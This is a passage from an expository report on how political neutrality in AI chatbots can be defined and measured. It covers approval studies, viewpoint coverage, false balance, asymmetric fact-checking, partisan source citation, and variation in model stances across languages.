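People liked the answers that argued their own side best, but not by much. On average, each side's approval was 0.06 lower, or about 8%, when it got a balanced answer instead. Replacing a balanced answer with a one-sided one lowered the other side's approval by 0.21. By these figures, a developer that gave everyone the same answers and wanted the highest average approval would choose one-sided answers only if more than about 78% of its users were on the same side. The widest party gap in the experiment on choosing models was equivalent to a split of about 60 to 40, so balanced answers would still get higher average approval at that degree of audience sorting.

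Approval from both sides was much harder to win on some issues. Balanced answers lowered conservatives' approval by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Because the answers gave both sides equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Even so, every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

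Most participants seem to have been mildly positive, although an average of 0.68 could also come from 68% strongly approving and 32% strongly disapproving. Across the seven statements, 42% of those who read a balanced answer gave it an average of at least 0.75 and 4% gave it 0.25 or less, compared with 34% and 14% for one-sided answers. People who disliked a balanced answer complained about poor clarity more often than people who disliked a default answer (20% against 10%), so better writing might raise approval on both sides.

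The balanced answers also had an advantage that a model in ordinary use would lack, because the researchers had already decided what the two sides were and had GPT-5.4 write a full case for each before combining them. The models wrote the default answers in response to a bare request for 150 words, with extended reasoning turned off, so these answers may differ from what people see in the apps.

### Sides are not parties

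Stray and colleagues divided participants by their position on each issue because party and ideology are imperfect guides to it. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which people's answers vary most. The first dimension ran from liberal to conservative, but a second accounted for almost as much variation. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty aligned more with the second than the first. Most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others.

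The analysis is rough because each participant answered only four of the 20 questions. All the issues correlated in the expected direction, so partisan sorting is visible in the data. But if an auditor compared Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of an answer about the death penalty, each group would include both supporters and opponents of it. The answer could get equal approval from the two parties even if death penalty supporters in both disliked it.

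The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall compared raters by party in a study whose questions the Washington Post later reused. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 evaluations of the answers' slant. According to Harrison, people in both parties thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which they could not reliably distinguish from neutral.

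Republicans and Democrats both saw a left lean in many answers, which suggests that those answers were to the left of both parties' zero points. If perceived slant depended only on the reader's politics, Democrats would have seen a right lean where Republicans saw a left lean. Suppose the two communities' zero points are at −0.4 and +0.4 and an answer is at −0.6. The first community perceives a slant of −0.2 and the second a slant of −1.0, so both would be happier if the answer moved right to −0.4. Moving it further right would please the second community at the first's expense.

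When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall simply added an instruction to the prompt telling the models to be neutral, people perceived less of a left lean, particularly Republicans. People also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model. With this instruction, for example, one of Google's models gave strong arguments for both sides of the death penalty debate and noted that the states disagree. But the neutral answers also contained more words like "complex" and "careful", which a model can add without adding any arguments.

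### Covering more than two views

An answer can seem neutral because it says very little. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how many viewpoints an answer represents. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. In the study, 1,208 Americans each wrote their views on three questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented those views, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it is at least 4 out of 5. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over 60 questions.

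Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the most common one, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted score, which counts people instead of viewpoints, would be 0.66.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Together, the eight models' answers covered only 69% of the viewpoints. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes it hard to reach an average of 4.

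These results look much worse than PARETO's, partly because the threshold for approval is higher. A rating of 4 out of 5 is equivalent to 0.75 on PARETO's scale, and PARETO's balanced answers averaged 0.68 from one side and 0.69 from the other. The two studies asked different questions, but at that threshold PARETO's balanced answers would, on average, have won approval from neither side.

Coverage and perceived neutrality may even conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's scores for perceived neutrality, using the 15 questions and seven models that the studies shared. The models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions, although people had rated it one of the most slanted models. This is weak evidence, because with only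 seven models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about a third of the time if the two scores were unrelated.

Adding a viewpoint never lowers a coverage score, but it can lower approval. In a 150-word answer, six viewpoints get 25 words each, which leaves little room to explain any of them. PARETO treated gun control as a dispute between two sides, so each side got a full paragraph, but people with a mixed position had to pick a side. Whether an answer passes can therefore depend on how many sides researchers recognise.

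Stray and colleagues' rule for choosing sides guarantees a 5% group a place only if the answer has room for 20 sides, but a small group that does get a place can have a great deal of power. Suppose 49% of people are on each side of an issue and 2% hold an extreme view. A balanced answer scores 0.68, 0.69 and 0.20 with the three groups, and a vaguer answer scores 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45. Neither answer scores higher with all three groups, so the equal-approval rule would choose the vaguer one because its scores are far more equal. This would make 98% of people less happy to satisfy 2%. Stray and colleagues note that their framework could instead balance approval in another way, such as in proportion to each group's size. That would solve this problem, but it would also remove much of the protection that equal approval gives to larger minorities.

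### Do people recognise a fair answer?

The hostile media effect could make equal approval very hard to achieve. In the original study, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab partisans the same American television coverage of the massacre in Beirut. Both groups thought the programmes, and the people responsible for them, were biased against their side. One reason was that each group judged the choice of facts and arguments by its own view of who was right. A viewer who thinks one side has a much stronger case will see equal time as favouring the other.

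PARETO's participants mostly didn't react like this to the balanced answers. But Vallone and colleagues studied committed partisans, while PARETO asked everyone to pick a side, including people who hardly cared about the issue. The survey recorded which side they chose but not how strongly they felt, so the averages may hide a committed minority who saw the balanced answers as hostile. This would fit the large loss among conservatives on abortion, an issue many people have firm moral convictions about.

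People are also bad at noticing bias in their own favour. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which participants thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally slanted. Similarly, in PARETO, participants' agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower on average for balanced answers than for one-sided answers that took their side. Stray and colleagues treat this as a sign that balance loses little approval, but it also means that people thought an argument for their own side was about as fair as an answer that presented both. Fairness ratings from one side are therefore weak evidence that an answer is fair, and a developer needs ratings from the other side too.

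This blind spot may explain why the two large rating studies appear to conflict. *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's essay on a later round of his research, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones, including those slanted toward their own party. In PARETO, people preferred answers that took their side. If Hall's participants tended to call an answer unslanted when they agreed with it, some of the answers they rated highly may have been ones that matched their views.

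The equal-approval rule also depends on a score of 0.68 meaning the same thing on both sides. Suppose conservatives trusted AI less and rated every answer 0.10 lower. The balanced answers would then score 0.58 and 0.69, and developers following the rule would have to make them more favourable to conservatives, although nobody's opinion of the arguments had changed. A group that knew how developers used the ratings could get the same result by deliberately rating every answer lower.

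Developers could instead choose answers that make each side give up the same amount of approval compared with its favourite answer. A side would then gain nothing by marking every answer down by the same amount. Both methods favour the balanced answers in PARETO's averages, where each side gives up 0.06. The two methods could well favour different answers on abortion, where the loss fell heavily on conservatives.

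### Approval is not accuracy

Both sides can approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues still expect their standard to push models toward accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave this for future research to test. The standard should work best against errors that hurt one side and that people on that side can recognise.

However, readers often fail to recognise errors, and an error that neither side notices won't reduce anyone's approval. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, check them with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot, and rate them again. When the chatbot correctly called a true headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points in one experiment and 1.09 in the other. When it wrongly called a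 true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, raising trust by 0.27 to 0.45 points.

Expert graders may catch some of these problems. *NewsBench* uses written rules that say an answer can lean politically by accepting one side's premises or by demanding more proof from one side than the other, even if readers don't mind. But an answer that satisfies the experts can still lose the trust of half the public, and equal approval is meant to prevent that.

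### From ratings to real use

A loss of 0.06 may be too small to notice in a single answer, but a regular user sees many. Suppose someone's approval of individual answers varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, and they compare a balanced model with one that takes their side. They would prefer the model on their side about 56% of the time after one answer from each, 67% after ten, and 92% after a hundred. Few people ask a chatbot a hundred political questions, and users may care more about how well it writes or codes. Still, a small average loss in a one-off survey doesn't show that partisans would stay with a balanced model.

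Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the AI again, and the answers correlated strongly with approval. People's actual choices are less encouraging. In their second experiment, He and colleagues let participants choose between the two fact-checking chatbots after seeing examples of the news outlets each one used, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64% of conservatives. But the experiment didn't offer a balanced chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have preferred one.

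PARETO's participants also didn't know which company's model they were rating, but real users know whose model they are using and hear politicians and commentators attack it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effects of such attacks. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

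Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another saw a general warning that AI can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning along with accurate information about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his donations to Joe Biden and other Democrats.

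Without a warning, the conversation reduced people's agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reduction was 0.93 points with the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 with the longer one, so these warnings weakened ChatGPT's persuasion by 23% and 28%. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the longer warning. The general warning had no detectable effect. People who saw the longer partisan warning wrote more, argued more, and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties.

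A developer can therefore lose some of its users' trust without changing any of its model's answers. Altman's record contained enough to make his company look hostile to either party, and a rival or a politician could do the same to most large developers. How much this would reduce approval of a balanced answer is uncertain, because DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue for one position, and people may be less suspicious of a model that presents both.

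Short experiments can also overstate the effects of everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Over eight weeks, it shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. The single conversation with ChatGPT, without a warning, had shifted beliefs by 0.84 standard deviations, about 25 times as much. One reason the eight-week effect was so small is that most people rarely or never saw the chatbot's argument.

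The field researchers add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged. If so, the real audience for political answers is more partisan than PARETO's participants, who were paid to read the answers. That audience should show a stronger hostile media effect and lower approval of balanced answers.

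## What is neutral when the sides disagree about facts?

PARETO's balanced answers could give each side a paragraph without misleading anyone, because the researchers had chosen issues on which people mainly disagree about values. But many political disputes are partly about facts. If one side is wrong, an answer that gives both versions equal space will misinform people, and an answer that corrects the error will look slanted to anyone who believes the false version. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) concluded that no chatbot's "neutral" answers can satisfy everyone in the United States, because left and right increasingly differ over basic facts. That is probably true, but a developer still has to decide which claims its model should state outright and which it should treat as open.

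### Four disputes in one question

The argument over voter ID contains at least four disputes, and a good answer would handle each of them differently.

People disagree about how much inconvenience to eligible voters is worth accepting for a given gain in security. This is a disagreement about values, which evidence cannot settle, so it is reasonable to give each side a paragraph.

It is an established fact that people rarely impersonate other voters at the polls. The law professor Justin Levitt looked for credible cases in US elections between 2000 and 2014 and found 31, while Americans cast more than a billion ballots. A supporter of ID checks might object that impersonation is hard to detect where nobody checks ID, which is a good reason not to treat 31 as an exact count. But if impersonation were common, many voters would arrive to find that someone had already voted in their name.

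The evidence on turnout is less certain. *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, 2021) compared states over a decade and found no significant effect on turnout. Justin Grimmer and Jesse Yoder studied the roughly 3% of North Carolina voters who had no ID, and estimated that the state's law lowered this group's turnout by 0.7 percentage points in the primary where it applied. They estimated a fall of 2.6 points in the next general election, although a court had suspended the law by then. The two results are compatible, because a fall of 2.6 points among 3% of voters changes total turnout by less than 0.1 points, which is too small to detect in a comparison between states. A model should report both results and explain why they differ.

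Finally, people disagree about which sources to trust. A supporter of ID checks may cite the Heritage Foundation's database of election fraud cases, while an opponent may cite the Brennan Center. Each may dismiss the other's source as partisan. A model can identify who runs each source and what that source counts. For example, the Heritage database includes offences such as vote buying, which an ID check wouldn't prevent.

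### False balance and false certainty

*False balance* means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one of them. The best-known research on it concerns climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Most climate scientists accepted the human contribution for much of that period. The reporters followed a neutral procedure, the professional norm of quoting both sides, and misrepresented the science as a result.

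Readers can't easily correct for false balance, even when they know how many experts are on each side. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) gave people these numbers for various economic questions. When he added one comment from each side alongside the numbers, people became worse at distinguishing the questions on which experts nearly all agreed from those on which they were divided.

Newspapers have since improved. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) found that about 90% of the articles they sampled from five countries between 2005 and 2019 accurately represented the human contribution to climate change. A chatbot could bring the old problem back if its developer applied PARETO's format of two equal paragraphs to every question. The format suits a question about a carbon tax, where both paragraphs can accept that humans are warming the planet and disagree about what to do, but not a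 question about whether humans are warming it.

The opposite error is to present a contested judgement as settled. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as calls grew for an investigation into whether the virus had come from a laboratory. US intelligence agencies later reached different conclusions about its origin. Removing the posts while the question was still open gave people who already distrusted the company a good argument against it.

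Loaded words also create false certainty when they attach a value judgement to a factual claim, as in "voter ID laws suppress votes" or "voter ID laws protect elections".

A model that states fewer false claims as settled tends to present more well-supported claims as open. If it states as settled every claim that is at least 95% likely to be true, up to one in 20 of those claims may turn out to be false. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes, but the model would present more well-supported claims as open. The mistakes may also affect one party more than the other.

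### One accuracy rule, unequal corrections

Even a neutral rule applied without mistakes could affect the sides unequally. If one side makes 10 false claims in every 100 and the other makes 20, a model that corrects every false claim will correct the second side twice as often. To equalise the corrections, the model would have to overlook 10 of the second side's false claims or "correct" 10 of the first side's true ones.

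A more realistic rule gives both sides something to complain about. Suppose the model corrects 90% of false claims but also 5% of true ones. For every 100 claims each side makes, it then corrects 13.5 from the first side (9 false and 4.5 true) and 22 from the second (18 false and 4 true). The second side still gets far more corrections, but a third of the first side's are mistaken, compared with 18% of the second side's. The more accurate side therefore has better grounds for disputing any particular correction.

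An auditor can't tell whether a model is biased from the number of corrections alone. If a model corrects one side 10 times and the other 20 times, the second side may have made twice as many false claims, or both sides may have made 20 and the model overlooked half of the first side's. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs an independent estimate of how many false claims each side makes.

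Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, looked for such an estimate on Twitter, now X. They studied 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 US presidential election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

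The researchers then asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By these ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Fact-checkers may lean left, so the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites, and got a similar result. MIT Sloan reports that the pattern held even when only Republicans did the rating. The researchers also found that conservatism was associated with sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, together covering 16 countries.

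Flam, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, describes a New York Post story that accused the study's researchers of inventing "fake science" to justify censorship. The libertarian magazine Reason anticipated that readers would ask who gets to define misinformation. Using Republican raters answers much, but not all, of this objection. The raters judged websites, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. Ordinary people may also rate a site lower because they have never heard of it. And the result depends on which 60 sites the researchers chose, since a list with more obscure conservative sites than obscure liberal ones would make conservatives' links look worse.

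The suspensions are harder to interpret than the links. Twitter didn't suspend people just for linking to unreliable sites, and in January 2021 it removed more than 70,000 accounts connected with the QAnon conspiracy theory. So the similar ratios for links and suspensions may be partly a coincidence, and they don't show that one caused the other. The researchers say they can't rule out bias by the company, and that politically active Twitter users aren't representative of Americans. They claim that unequal suspensions don't prove bias, which would be equally true if liberals had shared more misinformation.

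*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) avoids two of these problems by using X users' judgements of individual posts. In X's Community Notes programme, users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. From January 2023 to June 2024, 13,658 notes on Republicans' posts passed this test, compared with 5,911 on Democrats', a ratio of 2.3. Republicans did not post more than Democrats in a random sample of tweets.

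The ratio of 2.3 is the product of two smaller ones. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to pass (10.4% against 6.8%). If partisan note-writers caused the first difference by targeting Republicans, raters from both sides should have rejected a larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts, but they rejected a smaller share. If note-writers were mostly Democrats, though, they may have missed some of their own party's false claims, and cross-party rating can't supply notes that nobody wrote. The ratio also fell to 1.7 with one method of inferring which party a user supported.

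A chatbot that corrected false claims by a single standard would therefore probably correct American conservatives more often now, at least for the kinds of claims that spread on social media. The federal truth-seeking principle doesn't require corrections to be split equally between the parties. But a user whose side gets most of the corrections can't easily tell an accurate model from a biased one.

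### Will people accept a correction from the other side's chatbot?

The fact-checking experiments by He and colleagues offer encouraging evidence on whether people accept corrections, but less encouraging evidence on what happens when people choose who corrects them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web, but the researchers limited each to news sites on its own political side and told it to reflect that side's ideology. Half of the 132 headlines were true and the rest were false, and half would have been good news for each party.

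In the first experiment, 412 people rated eight headlines, then checked four with each chatbot. Most noticed which way the chatbots leaned, but this had little effect on how much the checks changed their trust in the headlines. When a chatbot correctly labelled a headline false, trust in it fell by 0.78 points on the five-point scale, and the chatbot's perceived political distance from the user had no detectable effect on the drop. For true headlines, distance mattered only when the news was politically unwelcome to the user. In those cases, a chatbot that seemed far from the user's politics raised trust less than one that seemed moderately distant.

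The 293 people in the second experiment had to choose one chatbot for all eight headlines, and most chose the one closer to their politics. This affected the accuracy of the information they received. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88 to 91% of true headlines, depending on the experiment, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86%. The gap was smaller for false headlines, where the left-leaning chatbot was correct on 90 to 91% and the right-leaning one on 85 to 91%. Since people tend to believe a chatbot's mistakes, these differences would affect what they think is true.

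Withholding a verdict wasn't neutral either. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points when the chatbot called them unverifiable, although it rose slightly in the second. Trust in false headlines fell in both. A developer that has its model decline to judge disputed facts may sometimes make people doubt things that are true.

The results probably overstate how well corrections would work if the chatbots drew on entirely separate sources. Both chatbots had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, so they shared some facts and differed mostly in framing. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of such sites may explain why they trusted some true headlines slightly less than liberals did, even after correct verdicts. People rated each headline immediately after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the corrections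 lasted.

### Choosing sources is part of the default

If a user asks about a Senate race without naming a source, the model or its search tool chooses one, and that choice is part of the default answer. Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan websites designed to look like local news, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

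The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, a left-leaning network, and the Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A voter who read either site's name in an answer would have no reason to suspect that a political campaign was behind it.

ChatGPT cited partisan lookalikes most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The published percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 answers for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. That gap is probably real, but smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard built its prompts around the sites it was investigating, so the 48.2% figure doesn't estimate how often chatbots cite those sites when answering ordinary election questions.

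Left-leaning lookalike sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These shares add up to the 48.2% total, so no answer cited lookalikes from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. A search tool that favoured recent, relevant articles would apply the same rule to every site and still favour whichever side published more, so a neutral procedure has unequal effects here too.

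The advantage can go to either party. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited a voter guide called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its election answers and Copilot cited it in 75%. One man controls the site, which he built with AI to influence chatbots. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

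Developers can influence these outcomes. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on a set of fake local-news sites that Google's products avoided promoting. Practical questions usually have an official source, but models often don't mention it. In a study of nearly 1,000 answers about elections in six states, States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%.

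Excluding fake local news is easier than choosing among real news organisations, since few people would openly defend fake news sites. Fox News complained that three chatbots largely ignored its report of a controversy about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate, when asked for the latest developments about him. Gemini cited a CNN video about his appeal to voters instead. A conservative could reasonably object to the selection in such an answer even if every sentence were true. A model can reduce the problem by naming each source's publisher and checking what outlets on the other side report, but it still has to decide which stories matter.

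Search engines also choose sources, and they don't necessarily do it better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines when asked about false narratives. But The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI studied chatbots' answers about the news, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors.

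### Facts for people who distrust the experts

To avoid false balance, a model needs a set of established facts that it states plainly whatever the user's politics. Rawls suggested such a set in *Political Liberalism*, where he thought citizens arguing about basic political questions should rely on common sense and on the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". This standard depends on who has to disagree for a conclusion to count as controversial. If public disagreement is enough, any determined group can remove a fact from the set by disputing it. If only disagreement among scientists counts, people who distrust scientists have to accept the facts on those scientists' authority.

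A better defence uses evidence that distrustful people can accept without trusting the institution. After the 2020 election, many Republicans didn't believe Arizona's official results. The Republican-led state senate hired a contractor whose chief executive had promoted claims of fraud. The contractor's hand count of Maricopa County's ballots gave Joe Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Donald Trump 261 fewer. Its report also raised doubts about thousands of ballots, and county officials disputed those doubts, so the argument continued. But for a sceptical user, a recount commissioned by Republicans is much better evidence than an assurance from the officials under suspicion. The ratings by Republicans in the research by Mosleh and colleagues are useful for the same reason.

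Cross-party agreement is too rare to require for every fact. Only 9% of the Community Notes that Renault and colleagues studied received it. Many of the others were probably bad notes, but a model that stated only what passed this test could say very little, and either side could block a fact it disliked. Such agreement works better as extra support for a claim that already has good evidence.

Some people will reject the floor anyway. Conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so distrust can sometimes be overcome, but persuading someone doesn't show that the model was right. A model can still tell people who remain unpersuaded how researchers reached a conclusion, what evidence would change it, and where experts have been wrong before.

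Both sides can approve of a mistaken answer, so maximum equal approval needs a change. A developer should first exclude answers that contradict the established facts, then choose the one with the highest equal approval from the rest. On the Arizona count, two answers that would pass the factual test are "baseless conspiracy theories have been debunked" and "a review ordered by Republican senators also found that Biden won the county." The answer citing the review would probably win more approval from Republicans, and it gives them a reason to believe it.

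## Does the political centre move between countries and languages?

Public opinion about a policy can differ greatly between countries, while facts such as the totals of an Arizona recount stay the same. In a Gallup poll in late 2024, 46% of Americans preferred a government-run health system and 49% preferred one based mostly on private insurance. In the 2023 British Social Attitudes survey, 82% of people thought taxes should be the main source of funding for the National Health Service, and 91% thought it should be free to use. A model that gives public and private insurance a paragraph each describes the American debate well, but most British readers would think it was promoting a fringe idea.

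Countries also argue about different things. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues collected 107 propositions for the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026, mostly from popular online voter guides. Several are about healthcare, such as whether central government should run it and whether tax-funded providers should be able to pay dividends, but none is about whether taxes should pay for healthcare at all.

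*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) was an early test of whose opinions models reflect worldwide. It compared a model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in many countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer from a particular country's perspective moved its answers closer to opinion there, though the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably have this effect. A user's country and language are therefore separate influences, but chatbot users always reveal their language and often don't mention their country.

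### The same request in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language changes what models write when the prompt is neutral. The study tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including healthcare, immigration and democracy. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten simply about it, or about 74,000 in total. One prompt asked for a news article about climate change, focused on mitigation and "supporting" environmental policies. The opposing and neutral versions replaced "supporting" with words such as "against" and "regarding".

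The researchers measured where the model's neutral passages fell between its own cases for and against, rather than on a left–right scale. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple classifier learned to distinguish the model's "for" passages from its "against" passages in the same language. The classifier then scored the neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The researchers put these scores on a common scale and averaged them to get the model's *neutral point* for that language and topic. Unlike a community's zero point, the neutral point is a property of the model's text.

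This method avoids imposing one country's idea of left and right on everyone else, but it makes the differences harder to interpret. Suppose an outside judge would place a model's neutral text at 0 and its case for a policy at +0.8 in both English and Thai, but its case against at −0.8 in English and only −0.4 in Thai. The neutral text is then halfway between the two cases in English and closer to the case against in Thai, so the neutral point moves relative to the two cases even though the judge would place the neutral text at 0 in both languages.

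Amayuelas and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for the same model, language and topic | 88.0% | Not included |
| Language, alone or in combination with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |

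Only 12% of the total variation was systematic, and language explained about five times as much of that as the choice of model did. The rest came from differences between prompts that made essentially the same request, and it hardly shrank when the researchers removed most of the randomness from the models' output. So rephrasing a request will usually change a single answer more than translating it will.

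No language leaned the same way on every topic. On democracy, the Arabic passages were furthest toward the case for and the Japanese ones furthest toward the case against. Chinese passages leaned much further than Portuguese ones toward the case for public transport, but Portuguese passages leaned further toward the case for the military. On healthcare, English was furthest toward the case against. The prompts asked for arguments for and against "medical services", which hardly anyone opposes, so this result may not reflect the American debate about insurance. The researchers also compared the neutral points with speakers' answers to the World Values Survey and found no reliable match, although 16 languages are too few to rule one out.

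The 11 models shifted in similar ways. Each model's pattern correlated with the average pattern of the other ten at a mean of 0.61, which suggests a common cause. Overlapping training text could be the cause, and so could the translated prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each English phrase once, and every model received the same translations, so one awkward word could have shifted all 11 models. Two kinds of automated check both flagged 124 of the 1,770 translated phrases, and 94 of these were the words that set the stance, such as "supporting".

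The researchers compared synonyms within each language to estimate how much such words matter. The neutral point moved by 0.16 when they switched synonyms, 0.28 when they changed the language, and 0.09 when they changed the model. Language probably matters beyond the choice of words, but separating the two effects would take a second, independent set of translations.

Amayuelas and colleagues also had a grading model compare the "for" and "against" passages. It rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and nearly always found that the "for" side received more help. Another grader rated only about 3% of a smaller sample as uneven, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

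### One war in 112 languages

On at least one subject, differences between languages resemble differences between countries. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages, how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten with a pro-Russian framing and ten with a pro-Ukrainian one. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and ranges from −100 to +100.

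The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. They scored −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, spoken in the Central African Republic. Chupilkin averaged the scores for each country's official languages and compared these averages with national politics. In countries with scores closer to the Russian side, the public tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). These countries also tended to have given Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). The correlation with United Nations votes was weaker, at 0.38.

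These correlations do not mean that people get answers centred on opinion in their own country, since the models' answers in Russian still lean firmly toward Ukraine. Some of the pattern could also come from the models' weaker performance in some languages. If a model performs poorly in Sango and gives more answers near the middle of the agreement scale, its score will move toward zero, which in this test looks like a move toward Russia.

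Neither Amayuelas and colleagues nor Chupilkin gave the models the user's country. When a question is in Swedish, it may be reasonable to assume that the reader lives in Sweden. That assumption is useful for a question about hospitals, because the answer can describe Swedish ones, but it is a poor reason to change an answer about who was responsible for a war.

Adapting a model to a community's language doesn't necessarily give it that community's politics. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kaminska (2026) compared four open models that shared a base model but had further training for different linguistic communities. The test covered ten disputed wartime narratives, including the denial of atrocities at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish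 a general rule, but developers shouldn't assume that a model trained for a community will share its political views.

### Where the developer is based

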